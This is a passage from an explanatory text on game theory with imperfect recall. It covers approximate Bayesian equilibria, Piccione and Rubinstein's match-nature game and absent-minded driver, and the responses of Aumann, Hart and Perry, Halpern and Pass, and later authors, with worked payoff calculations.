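The active player wants to match the other player's choice after a plus and do the opposite after a minus. Inactive players earn 0 regardless, so everybody should choose as if they were active. Each type's best choice depends on the choice of a type that is one level higher and has one sign fewer. There is no highest level, so a backward calculation has no starting point.

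If every type with a number of 10 or more chooses U, lower types can calculate backward from there. Only types with a number of at least 10 and a minus as their first sign make a mistake, earning 0.7 instead of 1. The active player is such a type with probability 1/1,024, so the ex-ante loss for both players together is 0.3/1,024, or about 0.0003. A high enough cut-off makes this loss as small as we like, so the game has a Harsányi ε-equilibrium for every positive ε.

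After receiving the signal, a type that makes the mistake believes it is active with probability ⅓, so it can gain 0.1 by switching to D. Raising the cut-off moves the mistakes to rarer types without making any mistake smaller, as with the operator who ignores an increasingly rare alarm.

Hellman proves that no other measurable strategy avoids the problem when ε is below 0.01. Roughly, almost every type must match or reverse the choice of the next type. Choosing U or D for one type therefore determines the choices of all types linked to it, and each linked group has two solutions that are mirror images. A measurable strategy must select a solution for every group at once, and any such strategy can be approximated by a rule that reads only finitely many signs. But if the rule reads the first 1,000 signs, a change in the 1,001st reverses the correct choice, so the first 1,000 provide no information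 about that choice. Hellman constructs a non-measurable equilibrium by solving each group separately. The published version of the paper, *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* (2014), also uses the game to give a shorter proof of Simon's result.

Hellman and Levy explain when the two definitions diverge. If some measurable rule picks one state from each linked group, exact Bayesian equilibria exist and the divergence disappears. If the groups are instead limits of larger and larger finite groups, and each type considers only countably many states possible, a Harsányi ε-equilibrium always exists but a Bayesian one may not.

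Beyond that class, an approximate equilibrium may not exist even under the ex-ante valuation. Simon and Tomkowicz (2018), in *A Bayesian game without ϵ-equilibria*, present a three-player game that has no measurable ε-equilibrium for small ε. Levy (2020), in *On games without approximate equilibria*, points out that this game has no ex-ante ε-equilibrium for such ε, so a game in which each player chooses a strategy once can have bounded payoffs that are continuous in each player's strategy separately and still have no approximate equilibrium. Levy left open whether this can happen with only two players.

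## A player who sees nature's move and then forgets it

In every game so far, players had perfect recall, meaning they could base each choice on everything they had learned earlier. The proof that the ex-ante and interim valuations agree relies on this property because it lets a player change a plan after one signal without changing it after the others.

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a problem with one player who lacks perfect recall. Nature goes left or right with equal probability. The player sees nature's move, then either stops for a payoff of 2 or continues. A player who continues forgets nature's move and must choose L or R. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass (2022) call this the match-nature game because a player who continues wants to match nature's move.

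| Nature's move | Stop | Continue, then L | Continue, then R |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

A strategy specifies whether to continue after left, whether to continue after right, and whether to choose L or R after continuing. This gives eight strategies without randomisation, two of which stand out.

- The right-hand plan stops after left, continues after right and chooses R. It is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.
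- The left-hand plan continues after left, stops after right and chooses L. It is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5.

Always stopping is worth 2, and no other plan is worth more than 0.5. Randomising cannot do better than the best of these plans, so the right-hand plan maximises ex-ante expected utility.

### A deviation that is not a strategy

Suppose the player adopts the right-hand plan and then sees left. Following the plan pays 2, while continuing and choosing L would pay 3. The left-hand plan has the same problem after right, where it pays 2 but continuing and choosing R would pay 4. Piccione and Rubinstein call a plan time consistent if no other continuation has a higher expected payoff at any signal the plan reaches. No plan in this game is time consistent, because the best payoff after left requires the player to choose L later and the best payoff after right requires R.

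The player's tastes have not changed, and Bayes' rule works as usual. Ex-ante utility is still the average of the interim utilities, since 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. But the player cannot carry out the deviation. Switching to L after left while keeping R after right is a combined plan worth 3.5, and following it requires the player to remember nature's move.

In the actual game, a player who switches from R to L does so after both of nature's moves. If the player also continues after left, the change in ex-ante utility is

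0.5 × (3 − 2) + 0.5 × (−2 − 4) = −2.5.

With perfect recall, the corresponding difference had only one term, for the signal at which the player reconsidered. Here it has a second term, the loss after right, which the player ignores on seeing left.

Halpern and Pass point out that switching plans is meaningless unless the player later remembers having switched. But a player who remembers switching to L after left can infer that nature went left. The game's description then no longer matches what the player knows, because it gives the player the same signal whether nature went left or right.

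Remembering the plan can matter even to a player who never reconsiders. Suppose that after right, L paid −6 and R paid 3, the mirror image of the payoffs after left. The left-hand and right-hand plans would then both be worth 2.5, so a player who forgot which one they chose could not work it out by recalculating the best plan. If they picked L or R at random, continuing would be worth −1.5, so they would do better to stop after either move and take 2.

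### A team that cannot communicate

Isbell proposed in 1957 that a forgetful player can represent an organisation. Its members want the same thing but act at different times, and either they cannot communicate fully or their instructions have to be simple. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, traces the idea to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who treated two bridge partners as one forgetful player.

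We can imagine the match-nature game played by a team of two. A scout sees nature's move and decides whether to continue, and a gunner then chooses L or R knowing only that the scout continued. They agree on a plan beforehand. When either reconsiders the plan, they can disobey their own instructions but cannot change the other's. Under the right-hand plan, a scout who sees left knows that the gunner will choose R, so continuing would give a payoff of −6. The gunner would even take the scout's decision to continue as evidence that nature had gone right. The scout therefore stops, as the plan requires.

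This removes the conflict, but it also makes worse plans stable. Under the left-hand plan, a scout who sees right expects the gunner to choose L, so continuing would yield −2, compared with 2 from stopping. The gunner knows that the scout continues only after left, so L is the best choice. The one-shot deviation principle fails because neither can gain by changing only their own action, yet the team would gain 0.5 if both switched to the right-hand plan.

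Always stopping can also be stable. If the gunner would choose L and R with equal probability, continuing gives the scout an expected payoff of −1.5 after left and 1 after right, both less than the 2 from stopping. The gunner is willing to randomise if they believe, when their turn comes, that nature went left with probability 0.4, because L and R then both have an expected payoff of 0. This belief is consistent in Kreps and Wilson's sense, since the scout's rare mistakes could occur after left and after right in the ratio 2 to 3. Always stopping is therefore part of a sequential equilibrium between the scout and the gunner in which the team gets only 2.

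Selten held that only teams should be modeled with imperfect recall, since game theory studies perfectly rational individuals, whose memory is unlimited. Halpern and Pass argue that game theory should also cover players who forget, and observe that most people in the middle of a game of bridge do not remember all the bidding and play.

### Expecting to follow the original plan

Battigalli's constrained time consistency applies similar reasoning to an individual. The player may change their action at a signal that the plan reaches, but must expect to follow the plan at every later signal that it can reach. They may imagine any behaviour at signals that the plan rules out. Battigalli justifies this by arguing that a player who has seen nothing that contradicts the plan will believe they have followed it.

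The right-hand plan passes this test. It reaches the choice between L and R whenever nature goes right, so a player who sees nature go left must expect to choose R after continuing. Battigalli proves that every ex-ante optimal plan passes. The test allows only deviations that change the action at one signal and possibly at signals the plan never reaches. These deviations are feasible strategies, so any interim gain would also be an ex-ante gain. With perfect recall, the test is equivalent to ordinary time consistency.

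The left-hand plan also passes, so the test does not guarantee optimality, but it does rule out always stopping. Under that plan, the player never reaches the choice between L and R, so a player who sees left may expect to choose L and earn 3 by continuing. Battigalli compares this reasoning to forward induction, since the player hopes that their later self will interpret unexpectedly continuing as evidence of a new plan.

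In this game the hope is hard to justify. A player who sees left counts on choosing L later, and one who sees right counts on choosing R, although the later signal is the same in both cases. Battigalli also questions such confidence in a different example. There, the confidence seems more plausible for one person than for a team, and its plausibility depends on the payoffs.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accept that constrained time consistency suits teams with communication problems. But they argue that someone who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. An officer in the field might be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but able to tell it whether to fire. Likewise, a person may forget the details of a long report but remember what they decided to do after reading it.

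If the scout could send the order "L" or "R", the team would earn 3.5, and its plan would be best after either of nature's moves. But the gunner would then receive different signals after left and after right, which makes it a different game. Battigalli had argued that a model should include such a possibility explicitly. In the match-nature game as described, his objection to the deviation is sound. Piccione and Rubinstein's example shows that the game may be a poor model of a person who forgets facts but remembers decisions.

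### Reconsidering several signals at once

Halpern and Pass look for a test that rejects the left-hand plan as well. In their ex-ante sequential equilibrium, players commit before play to strategies that must remain optimal at every signal. They may deviate only to other strategies of the game. A player who reconsiders at a signal can change their behaviour there and at later signals that can occur only after it. A player who sees left therefore cannot revise the choice between L and R, because they may also face that choice after seeing right.

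The left-hand plan still passes if players reconsider at one signal at a time, so Halpern and Pass apply the test to every set of signals. The choice between L and R can occur only after left or right, so a player who considers those two signals together can revise all three decisions, and prefers the right-hand plan. This comparison is the same as the ex-ante one because one of the two signals is certain to occur.

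An ex-ante sequential equilibrium exists in every finite game and is always a Nash equilibrium. In games with perfect recall, the definition agrees with Kreps and Wilson's definition of sequential equilibrium.

Hillas and Kvasov (2020), in *Backward induction in games without perfect recall*, note that the standard definitions of backward induction apply explicitly only to games with perfect recall. In their alternative, a player can deviate at any collection of signals but must evaluate the deviation conditional on at least one of those signals occurring. Suppose a player with the right-hand plan considers continuing after left and choosing L. This changes behaviour at two signals, and one of them is certain to occur because the player sees left half the time and reaches the choice between L and R the other half. The deviation is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5, compared with 3 for the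 plan.

Hillas and Kvasov also show why testing one signal at a time is too weak when there are other players. Player 1 can opt out, which gives 2 to player 1 and 6 to player 2, or let player 2 make two choices in a row, the first of which player 2 forgets before making the second. Both players get 4 from U followed by L, 1 from D followed by R, and 0 from any other combination. If player 2 plans D and R, player 1 opts out. Changing only one of player 2's choices would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0, so the plan passes a one-shot test. But a player 2 who reached these choices and could revise both would choose U and L, so player 1 should let player 2 play. Like the incumbent's threat to fight, the plan to play D and R deters player 1 only because player 2 never has to carry it out.

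#### When the player can remember a new plan

Halpern and Pass model interim reconsideration by adding a small probability ε that nature lets the player reconsider after seeing left or right. A player who reconsiders remembers the new plan. The best strategy is to follow the right-hand plan unless this opportunity arises, and in that case to continue after either move and then match nature. Its expected utility is (1 − ε) × 3 + ε × 3.5 = 3 + 0.5ε.

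The enlarged game has no inconsistency, because a player who has reconsidered receives different signals from one who has not. An interim sequential equilibrium of the original game requires the player to behave the same way with and without the opportunity to reconsider as ε goes to zero. In the match-nature game, the player who sees left stops without the opportunity and continues with it, so no such equilibrium exists.

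The answer changes if the player can reconsider the current action but will not remember doing so. Continuing after left would then lead to R and a payoff of −6, so the player keeps to the right-hand plan. Halpern and Pass show that this version corresponds in general to an equilibrium concept from Lambert and colleagues, in which a player controls only the immediate action at each decision. The conflict in the match-nature game therefore depends on what a player remembers after reconsidering, which the original game does not specify. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their construction makes other assumptions, such as allowing only one chance to reconsider.

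### Two ways to randomise

Imperfect recall also affects what a player can achieve by randomising. A player using a mixed strategy draws one complete plan at random before play and follows it throughout, while a player using a behavioural strategy randomises separately at each signal. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with a behavioural one that leaves the probability of every outcome unchanged, whatever the other players do.

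At each signal, the behavioural strategy uses only the plans in the draw that could have led to that signal. It assigns each action the total probability of the remaining plans that prescribe it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With perfect recall, the signal reveals all the player's own past signals and actions, so the same plans remain for every history that could have produced the signal.

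In the match-nature game, they do not. Suppose the player tosses a coin before play to choose between the left-hand and right-hand plans. This has an expected payoff of 2.75 and never results in −6 or −2. The player continues after left only if the coin selected the left-hand plan, and after right only if it selected the right-hand plan. Randomizing separately at each decision cannot reproduce this, because the player would need to choose L with probability one in the first case and zero in the second, although the signal is the same in both. A player who tossed a separate coin for each decision would earn only 0.875 on average.

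Conversely, replacing a behavioural strategy with a mixed one does not require perfect recall. Isbell showed that it is always possible if no signal can occur twice in the same play.

Mixed strategies offer no advantage to a single player, who can choose the best plan. They can matter against an opponent, as in a zero-sum game that Hillas and Kvasov adapt from Kuhn. Nature picks one of two players at random to move first. That player can quit and pay the other 1, or go on. If the first mover goes on, player 1 chooses S or D without knowing or remembering who moved first. S makes the other player pay the first mover 2, and D makes the first mover pay the other player 2.

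| Player 1's plan | Player 2 would go on | Player 2 would quit |
|---|---|---|
| go on, S | 0 | 1.5 |
| go on, D | 0 | −0.5 |
| quit, S | −1.5 | 0 |
| quit, D | 0.5 | 0 |

The numbers are player 1's expected payoffs. By choosing "go on, S" with probability ¼ and "quit, D" with probability ¾, player 1 earns 0.375 on average whatever player 2 does. This requires player 1 to coordinate the two decisions.

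If player 1 randomises separately, going on with probability x and choosing S with probability y, player 1's expected payoff is (1 − x)(0.5 − 2y) when player 2 goes on and x(2y − 0.5) when player 2 quits. Because 0.5 − 2y and 2y − 0.5 have opposite signs or are both zero, player 2 can always keep player 1's expected payoff at 0 or below. But against any fixed strategy of player 2, player 1 can earn at least 0.375 by choosing the better of "go on, S" and "quit, D". So no pair of behavioural strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

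A mixed strategy for a team is equivalent to the members tossing a coin together before they separate. Lambert and colleagues study players who do not coordinate their randomisation in this way. They prove that every finite game has equilibria in behavioural strategies if each player can change only the immediate action when reconsidering. In one such equilibrium of the zero-sum game, both players go on and player 1 chooses S. Player 1's payoff is 0, and changing either decision alone does not raise it, although changing both to "quit, D" would raise it to 0.5. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts are less suitable for a player who can plan several actions together.

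### How much the player must remember

Under perfect recall, a plan is ex-ante optimal if and only if it is time consistent. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a weaker condition also guarantees this equivalence. The condition requires that no signal occur twice in the same play. It also requires that if two histories diverge at a move by nature and lead to the same signal, the player received the same signals along both. The player may therefore forget their own actions but not what they learned about nature. The match-nature game violates the condition because two histories lead to the same signal even though the player saw left in one and right in the other.

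The one-shot deviation principle can fail even when a player forgets only their own actions. The player who forgets whether they chose U or D cannot improve on D and R by changing one choice. But if they can revise the whole remaining plan at the first choice, they will see that U and L is better.

The agreement can also fail when the player never learns nature's move. In a problem with the same structure as another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, nature randomly orders two questions, A and B. At each question, the player can stop or continue. They see which question it is but do not remember whether they have already answered the other one. Stopping at the first question gives a payoff of 2, stopping at the second gives −1, and continuing past both gives 1.

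The best plan is to stop at either question, which pays 2. But suppose the player plans to continue at both. At question A, the player thinks A is equally likely to be first or second, so stopping is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Continuing at A and stopping at B is worth 0, because it pays −1 if A comes first and 1 if it comes second. Following the plan is worth 1, so the player has no reason to change it at A or, by the same reasoning, at B. The plan is time consistent even though it pays 1 less than the best plan.

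A player who planned to stop at either question would know on seeing A that it was the first, but a player who plans to continue has to consider that they may have already passed B, which makes stopping look unattractive.

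## The absent-minded driver, who cannot tell two exits apart

The player who answered two questions in random order could see which question was in front of them, but did not remember whether the other had already come up. Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a driver who cannot tell which of two highway exits they have reached. The driver leaves a bar late at night and must take the second exit to get home, which pays 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and pays 0. A driver who passes both exits spends the night at a motel, which pays 1. The exits look the same, and at the second one the driver will not remember having passed the first. The driver knows all this before setting out.

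The driver is absentminded because he can receive the same signal twice in one play and cannot tell the two occasions apart. His strategy must therefore give the same instruction at both exits.

### The plan made in the bar

A driver who cannot randomise has two plans. Always exiting gives a payoff of 0 and always continuing gives 1. Neither gets the driver home, because that requires continuing at the first exit and leaving at the second.

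A driver who tosses a coin at each exit sometimes gets home. If p is the probability of continuing, the driver gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². Ex-ante expected utility is

U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

If the driver tosses a fair coin at each exit to decide whether to leave, his expected payoff is 1.25. The best plan is to continue with probability p = ⅔ and exit with probability ⅓, which gives 4/3.

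Isbell showed that randomising at a signal can raise a single player's payoff only under absentmindedness. In other problems, the payoff is linear in the probabilities at any one signal, so some plan without randomisation does at least as well. Here the payoff includes p squared because the driver may use p twice.

### Reconsidering at an exit

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomize and plans to continue. On reaching an exit, the driver knows that this plan leads past both exits, and so thinks each is equally likely to be the current one. Exiting then has an expected payoff of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, compared with 1 from continuing. But a driver who always exited would reach only the first exit, where the payoff from exiting is 0, so the belief that justified exiting would be false.

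The difficulty remains when the driver can toss a coin. Under the best plan, 300 trips produce on average 300 visits to the first exit and 200 to the second. If beliefs are proportional to visits, the driver is at the first exit with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5. In general, Piccione and Rubinstein divide the probability of reaching each history by the sum of these probabilities over all histories with the same signal. This resembles Bayes' rule, except that the sum is an expected number of visits rather than a reach probability. Here it is 1 + ⅔ = 5/3, which exceeds one because a single trip can include both exits.

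Now suppose that the driver can reset p for the present exit and any later one. From the first exit, the new value is worth 4p − 3p². From the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. The average is

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

The original p = ⅔ gives 1.6, while p = ⅓ gives the maximum, 1.8. The driver would therefore like to exit with probability ⅔ instead of ⅓, even though the driver's tastes have not changed and reaching an exit was certain. But if the driver made this change at every exit, the average payoff would be only U(⅓) = 1.

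The driver would change the revised plan too. If the driver continues with probability ⅓, beliefs become ¾ and ¼, and the best p is ½. Only p = 4/9 leads to beliefs, 9/13 and 4/13, under which the same p is again the best choice. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that exiting with probability 5/9 is the only time-consistent plan. Its expected payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the fair coin's. In a comment on their paper, Barton Lipman described an approach that also leads to 5/9, in which a driver at an exit assumes that whatever strategy they pick will apply now and at any later exit.

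The earlier proof that the two valuations agree grouped outcomes by the signal the player receives, with each outcome in exactly one group. Here both exits produce the same signal, so a driver who passes the first exit receives it twice. Replacing reach probability with a count of visits therefore changes the weights on the outcomes.

### Changing only the present action

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver's considerations in the bar and at an exit differ but are not inconsistent. At an exit, the driver can choose only the action taken there. The driver knows that the same reasoning applies at the other exit, but can coordinate the two choices only before setting out.

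Suppose the driver assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first exit and expects to continue with probability ⅔ at the other exit. Exiting now yields 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so its expected payoff is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing yields ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2 from the first exit and 1 from the second, so its expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The driver is indifferent, and so has no reason to abandon the plan to exit with probability ⅓.

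Piccione and Rubinstein had proposed this approach themselves, under the name "modified multiselves", and proved that every ex-ante optimal plan passes the test. They dispute only that it is the right reading of the problem. In their reply, they ask why a rational driver should assume that changing action now will not affect later behaviour, when identical circumstances may be about to recur.

Piccione and Rubinstein also offer a test. Suppose a computer program calculates the rational exit probability at each exit, and the driver can either follow it or replace it with a program that exits with some other fixed probability from then on. If the program always recommends exiting with probability ⅓, a driver who counts visits would sometimes replace it, for example if the alternative is ⅔. Only a program that recommends 5/9 would never be replaced. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that it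 is easy to devise another test that 5/9 would fail.

Schwarz (2008) raises a different objection in *The Absentminded Driver*. If the driver expects to continue with a probability below ⅔ at the other exit, continuing for certain is best now, and if the probability is above ⅔, exiting for certain is best. The driver is indifferent only at exactly ⅔, and then has no reason to choose ⅔. The same difficulty affects randomisation in ordinary games, where a player's indifference allows the opponent's strategy to be optimal.

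Schwarz also claims that the approach fails if the first exit leads to a motel worth 1, but it works there too. The best plan is then p = ½, and at an exit both actions are worth 2. A better example of failure is a driver who cannot randomize, with the first exit again worth 0. If the driver plans to continue, exiting once is worth 2 instead of 1, and if the driver plans to exit, continuing once is worth 4 instead of 0, so the driver has a reason to deviate from either plan. Aumann and his co-authors do not find this case very interesting, while Piccione and Rubinstein think it shows the paradox in its strongest form, since a theory of rational choice should apply to whatever options a person has.

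Joseph Halpern's solution restricts when the driver can reconsider. If the driver reconsiders only on first reaching an exit, that exit must be the first one, so the calculation is the same as in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a driver who infers something from wanting to change the plan should also infer something from not wanting to change it.

### Why the plan is worth 1.6 at an exit

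If the driver can change only the present action, they keep to the plan, but its expected value is 4/3 in the bar and 1.6 at an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Grove and Halpern pointed out a consequence of this difference: in the bar, the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but would refuse the same offer at the first exit they reached.

The difference comes from counting trips in one case and visits in the other. Under the plan, 900 trips end as follows.

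| End of trip | Trips | Payoff per trip | Exits visited per trip | Total visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disastrous area | 300 | 0 | 1 | 300 |
| home | 200 | 4 | 2 | 400 |
| motel | 400 | 1 | 2 | 800 |

The total payoff is 1,200, or 4/3 per trip. If we instead record the trip's final payoff at every visit to an exit, the 400 visits on the way home count 4 each and the 800 on the way to the motel count 1 each. The total is then 2,400 over 1,500 visits, or 1.6 per visit. The average is higher because trips that end in the disastrous area include one visit instead of two, so they count half as much as the others. The probability of ending there falls from ⅓ in the bar to 300/1,500, or ⅕, at an exit.

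This makes 1.6 a poor guide to what the whole trip is worth. Suppose somebody offers the driver 1.5 at each exit to give up the trip. A driver who compares 1.5 with 1.6 will always refuse and earn 4/3 on average, although accepting at the first exit would have paid 1.5. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, argue that the expected value of a game is not well defined for an absentminded player in the middle of it.

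Visit-counting does give good advice on other decisions, as a lottery in *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) shows. Suppose a car leaves the highway with probability ½ at each of two intersections. A passenger can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start, the probability of passing both is ¼, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At an intersection, a forgetful passenger who counts visits puts that probability at ⅓, because each successful trip includes two visits. By that estimate, the ticket gains about $3.33 on average.

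A passenger who buys a ticket at every intersection holds one losing ticket half the time, two losing tickets a quarter of the time and two winning tickets a quarter of the time. The average gain is −$15 − $15 + $35 = $5. Buying at every intersection is profitable even when judged from the start, because the passenger buys more tickets on average on winning trips than on losing ones.

Piccione and Rubinstein also show how visit-counting beliefs can come from ordinary Bayes' rule if the driver is uncertain about the time as well as the route. Suppose the current time is equally likely to be the first or the second moment at which a driver could face an exit. A driver at an exit can rule out the case in which it is the second moment and they have already left at the first exit. The probabilities of being at the first and second exits are then in the ratio 1 to ⅔, which again gives 3/5 and 2/5.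 On this account, the driver learns at an exit that they have not yet left the highway, so a change of preference would be a response to evidence. The driver in the bar would still want to commit to exiting with probability ⅓, however, and might regret the commitment on the road.

Another difficulty is that whether the driver is at the second exit depends on his own choices. In Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty, states of the world do not depend on what the person does. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that one could therefore reject the usual maximisation of expected utility at signals like the driver's.

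### Two drivers instead of one

Itzhak Gilboa removed the absentmindedness from the model altogether. In his version, two agents with the same payoffs each make at most one decision. Nature decides at random which of them faces the first exit, and neither knows the order. If one agent continues with probability c and the other with probability q, the expected payoff of both is

½ × [c(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3c)] = 2c + 2q − 3cq.

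The first agent gains from raising c if q is below ⅔ and from lowering it if q is above ⅔. The only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike is c = q = ⅔, which has an expected payoff of 4/3, the same as the best plan made in the bar.

The game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always continues and the other always exits. They get home whenever the agent who continues is first, so the expected payoff is 2, more than the single driver can achieve. Piccione and Rubinstein give this as a reason to doubt that the two-agent game is the same problem. They also find it hard to believe that anyone would think of themselves as two people who take each other's behaviour as given.

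Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argue that standard experimental methods cannot make a person absentminded or verify that they are. They instead had pairs of participants play Gilboa's game, each pair making up one driver, and compared repeated play with fixed and changing partners. With random rematching, they found strong support for the equilibrium in which agents continue with probability ⅔. Rematching matters in theory because a fixed pair could learn to take different roles and earn 2. The experiment does not test how one forgetful person would reason at an exit.

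Levati and colleagues compared choices at a planning stage with choices at an action stage in a modified version of the problem. They conclude that people's real decisions under absentmindedness can be time-inconsistent when people cannot commit themselves.

### Matching beliefs to a theory of choice

The proposed solutions combine an assumption about the driver's beliefs with a separate assumption about what a change of action implies for the other exit. Causal and evidential decision theory differ on the second assumption. In causal decision theory, a person considers only what an action brings about. Exiting now does not cause the driver to exit elsewhere, so the driver takes behaviour at the other exit as fixed. In evidential decision theory, a person treats their own action as evidence. Exiting now is strong evidence of exiting at any identical-looking exit, so the driver assumes that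 a new probability of exiting applies at both exits.

The driver can also form beliefs by keeping the original probability of each complete trip and dividing it equally among the visits in that trip, instead of counting visits. Under the best plan, the trip that ends at the first exit has probability ⅓. The longer trips have total probability ⅔, half of which goes to each exit. The driver therefore believes they are at the first exit with probability ⅓ + ⅓ = ⅔.

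The names for these beliefs come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without remembering any earlier awakening. "Thirders" count awakenings and give heads probability ⅓ on waking, while "halvers" keep it at ½.

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study two pairings, visit-counting with causal decision theory and halving with evidential decision theory. Under either one, every ex-ante optimal plan is stable, meaning that a player at any signal has no reason to change it. Under other pairings, the driver can have a reason to change an optimal plan.

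| Beliefs at an exit | What a new exit probability affects | Resulting exit probability | Ex-ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| visit-counting | this exit only (causal) | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| halving | both exits (evidential) | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| visit-counting | both exits (evidential) | 0.47 | 1.28 |
| halving | this exit only (causal) | 0.26 | 1.32 |

The 0.47 in the third row differs from the earlier 5/9 because an evidential driver revises beliefs along with the plan. When considering a new p, this driver takes it as evidence about past behaviour too, so the probability of being at the first exit becomes 1/(1 + p). Schwarz calculates that the plan's value at an exit is then (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53, giving an exit probability of 0.47. In the calculation that led to 5/9, the driver kept beliefs fixed while comparing alternatives, and the beliefs had to fit the plan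 only once it was chosen.

Under evidential decision theory, a halver's best choice at a signal is also the best ex ante, given the rest of the plan. This is because the probability of receiving the signal at least once does not depend on what the player does there, so the player's beliefs about complete trips are the original probabilities divided by a constant. The driver is certain to reach an exit, so the constant is one and the two calculations are identical. Schwarz concludes that a halver faces no paradox, and that even a causal decision theorist should assume the same p at both exits.

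A halver who evaluates each visit separately can accept bets that lose money on average. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, nature goes left or right with equal probability, and the player receives the same signal once after left and twice after right. At each signal, someone offers a bet that pays $1.10 if nature went left and loses $1 if it went right. The halver assigns probability ½ to left and so expects to gain $0.05 from the bet. But a player who accepts every time wins $1.10 after left and loses $2 after right, for an average loss of $0.45.

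A visit-counter who considers one visit at a time gives left probability ⅓ and rejects the bet. An evidential halver also rejects it, because accepting now implies accepting twice after right. Both count the repetition once, the visit-counter in the beliefs and the halver in the effects of the choice. A visit-counter who also assumes that the choice applies to both exits counts the repetition twice, and a halver who considers one visit at a time leaves it out.

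### The interim gain as a slope

We can see why visit-counting fits causal decision theory by temporarily treating the probability of continuing, c, and the probability of exiting, e, as separate variables. The driver's ex-ante utility is U = 4ce + c². Its partial derivatives, which measure how fast U changes as one variable rises with the other fixed, are 4e + 2c for continuing and 4c for exiting. At c = ⅔ and e = ⅓, both equal 8/3. Dividing by the expected number of visits, 5/3, gives 1.6, the interim value of each action at an exit.

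Tewolde and colleagues prove in general that the partial derivative of ex-ante utility with respect to an action's probability equals the expected number of visits to the signal times the interim value of taking that action once. With perfect recall, the ex-ante gain from a new continuation was the reach probability times the interim gain, whatever the size of the change. Under absentmindedness, the expected number of visits replaces the reach probability, and the relation is exact only for infinitesimal changes.

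For the driver, raising p by an amount d changes ex-ante utility by

(4 − 6p)d − 3d².

The first term is the effect of changing the action at one exit at a time, and the second arises because the driver changes it at both. At p = ⅔ the first term is zero, so a causal driver sees no gain or loss from a change, but any change actually lowers utility by 3d².

A plan is therefore stable under the visit-counting, causal pairing exactly when no small shift of probability between actions raises ex-ante utility at a positive rate. This first-order condition defines a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, and every best plan satisfies it.

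The theorem assumes that signals sort the player's decision points into separate groups. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* considers variants that drop this assumption, such as a driver who recognises the first exit but at the second thinks they could be at either. In such a variant, a plan that is best in the bar can fail the single-action test at an exit. A driver with more information may also do worse than one with less.

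### Stable plans that are far from the best

Suppose a player faces the same choice between L and R twice and cannot tell the two occasions apart. Choosing L both times gives a payoff of 1, choosing R both times gives 2, and choosing one of each gives 0. No single deviation from always choosing L raises the payoff, just as none from D and R did for the player who forgot their first choice, even though always choosing R gives twice as much.

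If r is the probability of choosing R, ex-ante utility is (1 − r)² + 2r². The two plans without randomisation are stable, and so is r = ⅓, even though it gives the lowest possible ex-ante utility, ⅔. The slope is zero at this minimum, and a test that considers one occasion at a time cannot distinguish a minimum from a maximum.

An evidential player would reject both inferior plans, because switching to R now implies switching on both occasions. Evidential stability is therefore the stricter requirement, but it does not guarantee the best plan when there are several signals. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a player first chooses L, C or R, and after choosing L faces the same choice once more. The player later chooses X or Y. The sequence L, R, X pays 5, choosing R immediately and then Y pays 1, and everything else pays 0.

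The plan "R, then Y" is worth 1. Given Y, no choice is better than R at the first signal, and given R, no choice is better than Y at the second. The plan is stable under both pairings. But mixing L and R equally and then choosing X earns ¼ × 5 = 1.25, an improvement that requires changing behaviour at both signals together.

With an opponent, the only stable behaviour may be a valley. In a game from Lambert and colleagues, a policeman chases an absentminded driver and waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the second. A camera always catches a driver who takes the second exit. The driver earns 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, and the policeman loses 1 if the driver escapes. If the driver continues with probability p and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q, the driver escapes with probability

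p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For any fixed q between 0 and 1, this curve bends upward, so the driver does best by always continuing or always exiting. The policeman could anticipate either choice, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

If the driver controls only the present action, the game has an equilibrium with p about 0.62 and q about 0.45. Both players are indifferent at this equilibrium, and the driver escapes with probability 0.38. Against the same policeman, a driver who always exited would escape with probability 0.55. The equilibrium exists only because the driver at an exit cannot change both decisions at once.

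### Why the best plan is hard to compute

An absentminded player's utility is a polynomial in the probabilities of their actions, so finding the best plan means maximising a polynomial. Tewolde and colleagues show that, conversely, one can turn any polynomial in such probabilities into a decision problem with imperfect recall. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

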